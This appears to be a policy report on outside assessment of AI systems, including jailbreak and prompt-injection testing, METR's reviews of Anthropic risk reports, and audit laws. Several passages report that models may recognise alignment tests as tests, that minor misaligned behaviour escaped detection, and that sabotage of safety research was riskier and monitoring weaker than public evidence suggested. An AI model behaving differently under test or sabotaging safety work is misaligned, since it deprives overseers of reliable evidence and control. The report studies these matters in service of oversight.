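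The time testers need to break a model's safeguards can show whether the safeguards are improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. This improvement puts off casual attackers. But the time needed depends on who is attacking and how well they know the system, and several hours is little work for an organised criminal group.

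Experts are most useful when they test a system again after its developer has fixed the safeguards. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's attack, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented AISI from verifying the final set-up. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate external red-teaming campaigns. This is good evidence about known attacks, but experts would have to attack the final version again to find out how many hours a new one would take.

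The bank should ask who the experts were, how long they had, how much they knew about the assistant, and whether they tried again after each repair. The testing effort should match the threat. OpenAI warns that testing with too large a budget can overstate a risk. From a month of work by a dozen specialists, the bank would learn little about the risk from a thief who wants a $100 refund, but more about the risk from a gang that could sell a working method to thousands of others.

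### How much a report can publish

A report on an attack test can help criminals if it contains the attacks. ISED's paper therefore recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous data, details that would help someone repeat an attack, and test questions that developers might later use for training. Evaluators should disclose the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

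For the refund test, a public report could safely include:

- the version of the assistant and its underlying model, the safeguards in place and the test dates
- the number of attempts, conversations and distinct attacks
- the attackers' expertise, time and budget, and whether they could adapt
- the number of successes with a confidence interval, and how the laboratory counted them
- how many attempts it excluded because of refusals, faults or cheating
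- who paid for the test

None of this reveals what a thief would need to type, so a supplier that withholds it for security reasons is probably hiding a weak test or hasn't thought about the question. A breakdown by type of attack is riskier to publish, because it would show thieves where to start if, for example, attacks in one language succeeded ten times as often as the rest.

ISED's paper deals with such cases by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations can see more under suitable controls, and developers or system owners may need the full findings to fix the weaknesses. The bank doesn't fully fit any of these groups, because it runs the assistant but can't repair the model. It has a good case for seeing the breakdown confidentially, since it needs to know which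 refunds to refer to staff. It should write this right of access into its contract with the supplier before the test, when the supplier doesn't yet know whether the results will be embarrassing.

ISED's paper says that evaluators may have to keep a large proportion of a test set secret to prevent contamination, and that they still disagree about how much. Outsiders then can't tell whether 2,000 secret attacks are varied and realistic or all versions of the same weak request. An assessor can read a random sample, count the distinct kinds of attack and check that the developers hadn't seen the attacks. If the supplier includes those facts in its claim, the statement can confirm them without disclosing any of the attacks.

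## How much outside assessors can see and what their reviews conclude

The value of an outside assessor's conclusion depends on what the company let the assessor see. For example, an assessor who can read September's attack logs can check the supplier's count of refunds, but even a skilled assessor can't check it only by chatting with the assistant.

### Kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessors of AI work from public information and publicly available products. They want auditors of frontier companies to have access to far more, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Each kind of access would support a different sort of claim about the bank's assistant.

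| Access | A claim it could support | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public use | This attack produced an unauthorised refund today | Which version and safeguards were running |
| Test access to a known version | September's attacks succeeded against version 3.1 in 0.6% of attempts | That customers get the same version and settings |
| Company records | The payment system paid 14 unauthorised refunds in September | That the records are complete and unaltered |
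| Staff interviews | Engineers can change the assistant's instructions without review | That staff know the answer and speak freely |
| Model internals and training data | The developer didn't train the model on the attacks later used to test it | That the developer handed over the right model and all the data |
| Working inside the company | Controls run on ordinary days, not just during an inspection | Whatever the company keeps out of view |

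An assessor needs much less access to prove a weakness than to rule one out. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, but the tasks weren't hard enough to show its limits. METR judged the model probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident view would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

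METR got more information about the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Its review was therefore broader but depended more on Anthropic's records being right. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

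Even generous access to documents has limits, because a company can't disclose a fault it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 SecureBio published a pilot review of the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February risk report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that SecureBio had the unedited report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible. Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* how Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in August, after finding that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges. To find that fault, an assessor would have had to check whether the filters were running as well as read about them.

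Companies also have reasons to limit access, since an assessor can leak secrets or be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it.

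### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company deserves. Limited and reasonable assurance describe how much work an assessor did. AALs also reflect how much the company let the auditor see and how much the auditor had to trust the company's statements.

| Level | Scope | Access | What remains on trust | Feasibility |
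|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems | Limited non-public information | Much of what the company tells the auditor | Feasible; the best practice of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Systems, plus a fuller view of risks across the company | More non-public information | Less of what the company tells the auditor | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks | Deeper again | Fewer assumptions, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
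| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Enough to detect any material deception | Very little that could change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The scale is meant for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, so it would fit the maker of the bank's underlying model better than the supplier of the assistant, but the steps are easier to picture with the assistant. At AAL-1, an auditor might test version 3.1 and accept the supplier's word that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the tested version with the release records and ask engineers who can change it. At AAL-3, the auditor might also trace how the supplier builds and releases every version. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the supplier had prepared a safer copy just for the test.

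Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the new technology and better-organised auditing that the two highest levels need.

Published criticism seems to concern the assessors more than the scale, but the scale has weaknesses too. A single number can hide an uneven audit, such as one where the auditor saw all the security records but nothing about training. Buyers may also mistake the level for a grade of the company's security. A salesperson could advertise "audited at AAL-2" even if the auditor concluded that the security was terrible. Contributors to the proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work or influence if companies adopted it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong,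 and the best assessors could already reach the level the contributors recommend as a baseline.

### October 2025: agreement after a corrected answer

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a well-informed outside assessor can conclude. In these reports, Anthropic rates the danger from its own models and explains its reasons. The reviews don't follow ISO/IEC 17029, but each involves a claim, evidence and an outside decision. They resemble validations more than verifications because the claims are largely about what models might do in the future.

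*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It rated this risk as very low, but not fully negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its evidence in unusual detail. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't passed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance and that Anthropic hadn't held back anything essential.

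METR then tried to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it wrote the review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, but one interview is not much evidence about a large company.

A follow-up question was more useful. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an assessor who accepted the checklist without asking further would have relied on a mistake.

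For each major claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR defined critical issues as those likely to affect the main conclusion, which is close to what auditors mean by a material error, and it found none. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones.

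**METR agreed that the risk was low**, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. But it thought Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also thought the tests could have missed some misaligned reasoning, and wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

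A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR also examined what Anthropic had cut from its own public report and judged the cuts reasonable. It identified the only cuts that were material to its assessment, which concerned how much computing power went into Opus 4 and how the two models differed, so readers knew where they had to rely on METR.

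### March 2026: agreement that relied on later experience

Anthropic similarly claimed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. According to METR (2026), the non-public evidence included five passages cut from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was again about the alignment tests. It knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there might be more.

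METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use this new evidence, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't establish that the evidence available at release was good enough. Similarly, if an assessor confirmed in June that the bank's assistant was safe to launch in January because no thefts had occurred since, that wouldn't establish that the bank had good enough evidence in January.

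### May 2026: a report that didn't support its conclusion

METR's next review covered a different risk, that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low. It gave METR additional non-public material, including an internal review and internal monitoring results. METR also used information from an earlier review.

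METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Much of its criticism was about Anthropic's survey of employees on their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the wording poor. Its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, that would change the result by five percentage points.

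The reasoning also had a gap that better arithmetic in the survey would not have closed. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

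Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, has the same central finding as the first, so the planned changes didn't solve the main problem. METR published both reviews, as it had in March, and advised readers to use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both is good practice because readers who see only the final version can't tell whether the company's own process produced a sound argument or the assessor had to repair it.

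#### What it means to decline

The May review is a mixed case under ISO/IEC 17029's idea of a statement, because METR confirmed that the risk is very low but declined to confirm that the report shows this. A company could truthfully quote the confirmation and leave out what METR declined to confirm.

Financial auditors give an adverse opinion when they conclude that the accounts are materially wrong, a disclaimer when they can't get enough evidence to decide, and a qualified opinion when they can confirm everything except a stated problem. These differences would matter to the bank. If an assessor found 40 unauthorised refunds in 2,000 attempts, the bank should reject the 0.6% claim. If the assessor couldn't decide because the laboratory had lost half its logs, the assistant might still be good, and the bank should ask for another test.

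### October 2026: the right rating for the wrong reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report divides its argument into eight numbered claims, for example that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small, so an assessor can reject one claim without rejecting the rest.

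Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

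METR agreed that the risk was low, but according to 春夏冬 it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one. Some real incidents belonged to a category of misbehaviour that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which weakened the case for expecting few others.

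METR had other grounds for thinking the risk was low, but it wouldn't rely on Anthropic's methods to warn of a higher one. A correct finding of low risk doesn't show that the methods would detect a high risk, just as a smoke alarm's silence in a house that isn't on fire doesn't show that the alarm works.

The reason for agreement also affects how long the agreement lasts. If strong safeguards had kept the risk low, they might still work with a slightly better model, but a low risk that depends on limited abilities has to be reassessed for every more capable model. By the time METR published in October, Anthropic had already issued a system card for Mythos 5.1, which the July assessment didn't cover.

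The internal report included withheld material on past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading it, METR thought that two kinds of sabotage of safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld pieces of information and red-team the whole monitoring system. METR still agreed with the overall rating of "low", so a reader who saw only the rating would have missed these findings.

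### More access, with more left out

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the models' internal design.

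Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators get what Anthropic thinks they need for a narrow question and publish only with its approval.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, but the evaluators may say whether they think a removal was justified.
- In the third, which so far includes only METR, they have similar publication rights and can watch training and safeguards from inside.

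Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into a category it can remove, but evaluators in the top two tiers can at least tell readers that something is missing.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive non-public data and let METR share its broadest conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

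METR says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently. Outsiders can't check which reading is better, but a second evaluator with the same access could. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators in the third tier.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied that assessment. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the risk is high. The possible crossing is more useful to a relying party because it bears on whether Anthropic should already have been acting differently.

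#### Whether access makes an assessor independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. Anthropic defines independence in terms of shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, so its definition might not cover friendships.

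The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model, whereas a bank examiner has legal authority. The objection about independence is less clear-cut. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five of these reviews, which could reflect low risk, friendly relations or both. But a captured assessor would be unlikely to publish that the company's evidence was inadequate, as METR did in May.

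An assessor can also reduce its dependence on one company by examining several at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had a right to approve publication. But METR warned that it hadn't designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. More access also doesn't make up for weak methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

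### What the bank can take from these reviews

METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks and provide almost no evidence about risks such as improper refunds. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection among its reasons for thinking the model was unreliable at complex tasks and therefore less able to carry out sabotage. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about reliability. Still, a bank that feared prompt injection and read only "very low risk" could have bought a model that its developer openly described as susceptible to it.

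The form of the reviews applies much better to the bank's assistant. An assessor could also judge the information, the reasoning and the conclusion separately, list the non-public evidence, and disclose whether the supplier could veto or cut the review's text. The supplier could confirm in writing that customers get the version the laboratory tested, that it added no filter just for the test, and that it knows of no successful attack it hasn't disclosed. The assessor could then put the same questions to an engineer who hadn't seen the supplier's answers.

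## Legal duties to use outside assessors and who checks them

METR can read Anthropic's records because Anthropic lets it. A law could give assessors access that a company can't withdraw, but few laws did as of December 2026. None of the rules below seems to require the bank's supplier to let an outsider attack its refund assistant. Most cover either the developers of the most capable models or uses of AI that lawmakers consider high-risk.

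| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it call for an outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties starting in stages | Only for some systems |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | No, but the developer must test the model |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Yes, with two exceptions |
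| California SB 53 | In force | No, but developers must disclose how they use one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | No; they concern the assessors themselves |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | No; it orders a study of licensing |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes |
| Bills in Congress | Proposed | They rely mainly on government evaluators |

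### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

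1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

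An auditor working under this accord might discover a fault like Anthropic's leaving its bioweapon filters off for 11 months, but would have no reason to check whether a bank's AI assistant pays improper refunds.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed there. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

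The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor with nothing to audit in January may be tempted to help write the standards. If it did, it would be reviewing its own work in the spring.

None of the four layers involves publishing what the auditor finds. The bank might read that the maker of its underlying model had hired an auditor but never learn that the auditor was alarmed. Companies also face no penalty for missing a deadline. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but the companies' pledges to it remain voluntary. A company that falsely told customers it had hired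 an auditor could still be in legal trouble, because consumer protection law generally forbids deceptive claims.

#### Criticism of the accord

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues in Fortune that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). One might give a skilled team three months with its staff and logs, while the other might pay a friendly consultant to read its policies for a week.

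Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and could gain from rules that favour established, accredited auditors. But she is right that the definitions are missing, and this matters more because the companies also choose what the auditors look at. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

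The accord's supporters present it as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and according to the text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord may have its most useful effect on signatories that have had little outside review.

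### US state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Because the law requires disclosure and not an audit, a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

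*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts frontier companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check what they say. Much depends on how California implements the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports it deals with first. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. So far, the law probably does more to make companies disclose information than to check whether that information is correct.

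SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law limits "catastrophic" to risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Tricking an assistant into giving $100 refunds falls far short of this, since it would take ten million refunds to reach $1 billion.

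Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The White House accord leaves access and publication to the companies. New York and Illinois have both adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53.

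Two other laws enacted in California in 2026 cover auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The register helps buyers identify auditors, but they will need SB 813's standards to judge whether an auditor is any good. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under HB 797, a legislative commission is to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027.

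The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, praises all of these laws. It commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it is partly praising its own work.

### Federal orders and bills

The federal executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created an opt-in review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)). Government reviewers could find dangers that a private auditor would miss, especially if they can use classified information, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline the review.

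Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions the developers didn't intend.

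A government evaluator doesn't depend on the company for its next contract, which removes the main conflict of interest in private audits. But the government would have to compete for staff with AI companies that can pay far more, and it may have political reasons to approve or delay a model. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its yearly audits if one of them passed.

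### The EU

#### When a supplier may assess itself

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. These requirements include resistance to attacks such as manipulated inputs. Who carries out the check depends on the kind of system.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised technical standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an outside assessor that an EU country has designated. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product, which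 often involves a notified body too.

The bank's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act. It would be if the bank used it to decide which customers are creditworthy, but even then the provider could assess it without an outsider. A claim that the assistant "complies with the EU AI Act" therefore doesn't show that anyone independent has examined it.

The Act originally set deadlines of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. A supplier that already advertises conformity with the high-risk rules should be able to say which standards it used and who did the checking.

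#### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them and test them by attacking them, but the Act doesn't require outsiders to do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds that step. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, a signatory has qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it itself. It may skip this in two cases:

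- The model is, for that risk, at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can do this work, but it could also reward developers for a half-hearted search. A developer that offered evaluators two days of access and no fee might well get no qualified applicants.

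The Code defines a suitable evaluator in more detail than the White House accord does. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer sends any available reports from them to the European Commission's AI Office, so a public authority can read the findings even if the bank can't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, though it has promised the White House an external auditor.

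A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of this testing would measure the refund rate of the bank's assistant, because improper refunds aren't a systemic risk.

### Who should check the assessors?

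Illinois can order an audit every year, but the results will be of little use if the auditors are incompetent or afraid of losing the client. A government could deal with this in several ways, and could combine them.

#### Accreditation

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviews people who sell AI assurance about what their field lacks. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would start with accreditation, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN adds that people will always perceive bias when clients pay for assessments, so someone outside the relationship has to check the assessor. Accreditation might help both men's firms against cheaper rivals, but the bank does have the problem Brown describes, because it can't judge a prompt-injection laboratory by its website.

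However, an accreditation body needs a standard to judge assessors against, and Brown himself says there are "no hard standards" for what counts as sufficient testing. The body could confirm that a laboratory keeps good records and declares its conflicts of interest without knowing whether 2,000 attempts were enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Accreditation also still lets the supplier choose and pay its assessor, an arrangement under which qualified and certified auditors produced false reports in the Gujarat experiment.

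#### Government licensing

Losing a licence is a much stronger threat to a firm than losing accreditation, because it would have to stop selling audits, whereas firms that lose accreditation can often carry on selling unaccredited ones. A licensing authority could also require insurance, set rules on conflicts of interest and refuse to license firms that earn most of their income from one client. The EU imposes some of these requirements on notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider and carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

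Licensing may keep out the people who are best at the work. A large accountancy firm can fill in a 200-page application more easily than five researchers who are very good at breaking chatbots. If the requirements focus on paperwork, the bank may have to choose among licensed firms that have never attacked an AI system. If the state makes licences easy to get, they become another label that reassures people more than it should.

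#### An audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets rules for their work, inspects a selection of their audits and can punish them. The inspections are the most attractive part of this model for AI. An inspector could take the file behind the supplier's verification statement, recount the refunds and ask why the assessor accepted the missing logs. An assessor who knows this could happen has a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer otherwise.

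PCAOB inspections find many inadequate audits but haven't eliminated them. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, PCAOB staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB chooses many audits that look risky, but 39% is still high after two decades of inspections. Auditors can also try to cheat the inspector. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering audit work after obtaining stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

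AI assessments are also harder to inspect than financial audits. Financial inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting rules and a fixed set of books, whereas AI assessors often have to agree with each client on what "good" means, and the system may change soon after the assessment. An AI inspectorate set up now would have to write many of its rules while enforcing them. It could begin more modestly with random repeat tests like those in Gujarat, which require less agreement about theory.

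#### Liability for wrong statements

Suppose an assessor carelessly confirms that 0.6% of attacks produced a refund when the logs plainly show 6%. The bank relies on the statement and loses $200,000. If assessors have to pay for such mistakes, they have a reason to check more carefully, and their insurers have a reason to ask how they do their checks.

The bank may find it hard to recover its losses. Its best claim is against the supplier, provided that their contract guarantees the refund figures. It usually has no contract with the assessor, and courts in England and much of the United States broadly allow outsiders to sue a professional for negligence only if the professional knew they would rely on the work for a particular purpose. A statement addressed to the bank for its decision about the assistant would therefore give it a better case than one posted on the supplier's website. Before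 signing, the bank can ask the assessor for a *reliance letter*, in which the assessor accepts responsibility towards the bank, though perhaps only up to a fixed sum. If the assessor worked carefully and the supplier's claim was false anyway, the bank would probably recover nothing from the assessor.

A scandal over breast implants shows how uncertain a certifier's liability can be. The French company PIP filled implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, but had to act on signs that the devices might not meet the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation largely to national law, so patients with the same implants could get different results depending on where they sued.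 Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

Fathom reports that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field, and that insurers have little basis for covering them. A small laboratory that earns $50,000 from a test can't accept responsibility for every loss at every bank that later uses the assistant. A liability cap of several times the fee, agreed in advance, might be enough to make the laboratory careful without driving it out of the field.

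#### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It can protect evaluators or developers, but the case for protecting evaluators is much stronger. Someone who tests an assistant by trying to steal refunds may break its terms of use, and perhaps computer misuse laws, even if they report every weakness they find. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluation tools, thinks lawmakers could help a great deal by giving such testers legal protection, according to Fathom. Signatories of the EU's Code already promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing their models and publishing the findings, if the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately misusing users' data. It is hard to set conditions that protect real researchers without also protecting thieves who claim to be researchers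 once they are caught.

A safe harbour would reduce developers' liability if they passed an outside assessment. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This protection gives developers a strong incentive to be assessed, which voluntary schemes often lack. But it also encourages them to choose the most lenient assessor, and if the assessment is bad, victims bear the loss because they can no longer sue.

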